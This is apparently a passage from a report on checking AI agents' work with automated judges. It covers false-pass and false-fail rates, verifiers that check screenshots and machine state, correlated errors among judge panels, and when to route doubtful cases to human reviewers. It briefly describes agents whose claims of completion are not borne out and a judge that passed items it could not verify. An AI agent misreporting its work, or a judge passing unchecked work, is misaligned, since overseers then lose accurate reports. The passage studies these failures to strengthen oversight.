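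The judge's inputs need checking too. One of Scale AI's judges received only the text and tables of a financial memo, without its charts. Its output noted that it could not verify the charts, but it marked those items correct anyway. With a vision model's descriptions of the charts added to its input, the judge caught a bar that showed a loss as a gain.

### Evidence from the result itself

To reduce judges' reliance on the agent's own account, the Universal Verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It gives screenshots priority over the agent's claims and also checks for harmful extras, such as a warranty the user did not ask for.

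Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, and reran both judges on the verifier's newer model. Microsoft staff labelled the 140 runs in the first set below, and outside annotators labelled the 106 runs in the second.

| Judge and model | *f*, Microsoft set | *g*, Microsoft set | *f*, outside set | *g*, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
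| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The outside set is the better test, because the developers tuned the verifier on the Microsoft set. On the outside set, *f* was 60% and 40% for the two older judges and 8% for the Universal Verifier. The newer model accounts for part of that difference, but the older judges still passed more than a quarter of the failed runs when they used it. The drawback is that the Universal Verifier rejected nearly a third of the successful runs, though that figure is uncertain because the published rates imply that the outside set had only about 17 of them.

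It also took an expert three weeks and 32 rounds of changes to build. An AI agent that started from empty prompts reached about 70% of that quality in a day.

Screenshots can still mislead, because a screen may show an edit that the agent never saved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can also read the machine's files and databases after the agent finishes. It does not count the agent's claim of completion as proof, and it abstains if the evidence is insufficient.

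VeriCUA roughly halved *f* compared with a judge that used the same model but saw only the recorded run, from 15.4% to 7.7% on Android phone tasks and from 27.9% to 13.9% on desktop tasks. With abstentions counted as fails, *g* fell from 30% to 12% on the phone tasks but rose from 25% to 29% on the desktop tasks. Better evidence can therefore reduce both errors, which a stricter threshold cannot do. But the verifier needs access to the machine, and some facts leave no record on it.

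### Requiring several judges to agree

Suppose three judges each have a false-pass rate *f* of 20% and a false-fail rate *g* of 5%, and work passes only if all three approve it. If their errors are independent, a defective item passes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The false-fail rate rises to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

Judges tend to err on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

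A standard formula turns the correlation *ρ* into a number of effective votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For nine judges and *ρ* = 0.39, this gives about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. The formula measures how much information the average vote contains, so the result doesn't mean that any two of the judges could replace the nine. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task.

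Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Five small open models, each used with two prompts, had a correlation of only 0.21. Combining strong and weak models gave the equivalent of more independent votes, but weak models make different errors partly because they make more errors overall. The three strong models still had the most accurate majority, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel.

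*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Asking one model repeatedly helps least, since Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts by the same judge.

They also found that the beta-binomial model, in which some items are harder than others for every judge, predicted the accuracy of such repeated votes well. Applying it to the three judges gives a rough idea of how much requiring unanimous approval lowers the false-pass rate.

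| Correlation between errors | *f*, all three must approve | *g*, all three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 0.21 | 3.5% | 12% |
| 0.39 | 6.6% | 10% |
| 0.56 | 10% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 5% |

The studies did not measure correlation separately for defective and sound work, so these figures assume it is the same for both. With a correlation of 0.39, the panel cuts false passes by two-thirds, but it passes eight times as many defective items as it would if the judges' errors were independent. It also triples the cost of judging. A more lenient rule, such as the minority veto in the student-feedback study, rejects fewer sound items but also catches fewer defective ones.

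Adding a different kind of evidence may be more useful than adding another judge. In VeriCUA, for the same number of checks, adding visual evidence improved accuracy more than repeating the same kind of check.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

A verifier can also refer uncertain work to a person. VeriCUA abstained on 18% of the phone tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks, so a team that ran 1,000 tasks would have about 200 to review. Reviewing them would recover successful runs, which would lower *g*, but it would not lower *f*, because the remaining false passes are runs VeriCUA passed with confidence. To lower *f*, people have to review some of the work the verifier would otherwise pass.

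In the earlier audit example, 175 of the 875 passes were risky and contained 14 of the 20 missed defects. If people read those 175 before release and caught every defect, *f* would fall from 20% to 6%. If they caught 80%, it would fall to about 9%. At 20 minutes per item, the reading would take 58 hours. Reading 175 passes chosen at random would take just as long and find at most about four defects.

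People also pass defective work. The outside annotators in the Universal Verifier study first judged each run on their own, then changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the verifier's reasoning. The changes were nearly always from success to failure, because the reasoning included something they had missed. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 runs from another benchmark that people had labelled successful, and judged eight to be failures under their own guidelines.

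Showing reviewers the suspected error can therefore help, but it may also lead them to accept the verifier's mistakes. Having them record a verdict before they see the verifier's reasoning, as in that study, at least shows how often the reasoning changes their minds.

### Choosing for a given cost and review capacity

A team should start with changes that can reduce both false passes and false failures, such as giving the judge the evidence it lacks and testing each check on defective and sound examples. After that, the choice of further changes depends on how much harm a false pass does and how much work people can review.

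The table compares five arrangements for the 1,000-item batch with 100 defects, assuming a loss of 1 per false fail and a correlation of 0.39 between judges. Human reviewers miss 20% of the defects they read and reject 5% of the sound items, and their errors are unrelated to the judges'. The losses exclude the cost of judging and reviewing.

| Arrangement | Items people read | False passes | False fails | Loss if a false pass costs 1 | Loss if it costs 9 | Loss if it costs 50 |
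|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0 | 20 | 45 | 65 | 225 | 1,045 |
| One judge, and people decide on everything it fails | 125 | 36 | 2 | 38 | 326 | 1,802 |
| One judge, and people read the 175 riskiest passes | 175 | 9 | 53 | 62 | 132 | 493 |
| Three judges must all approve | 0 | 7 | 89 | 96 | 149 | 422 |
| Three judges, and people decide when they disagree | 108 | 13 | 15 | 27 | 127 | 640 |

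If a false pass and a false fail do equal harm, having people decide when the judges disagree is the best arrangement. If a false pass does nine times as much harm, this is still slightly better than having people read the riskiest passes, and it needs fewer reviews. But a team with no reviewers would then do nearly as well by requiring all three judges to approve. Reviewers would reduce its loss by only about 22 units, so the 108 reviews are worthwhile only if the burden of each is less than a fifth of the harm from a false fail.

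When a false pass does 50 times as much harm as a false rejection, it is best to require unanimous approval and allow no appeal, because reviewers who can overrule a rejection accept some defective work that had been caught. Having people settle disagreements would work as well only if they missed at most about 5% of the defects they read.
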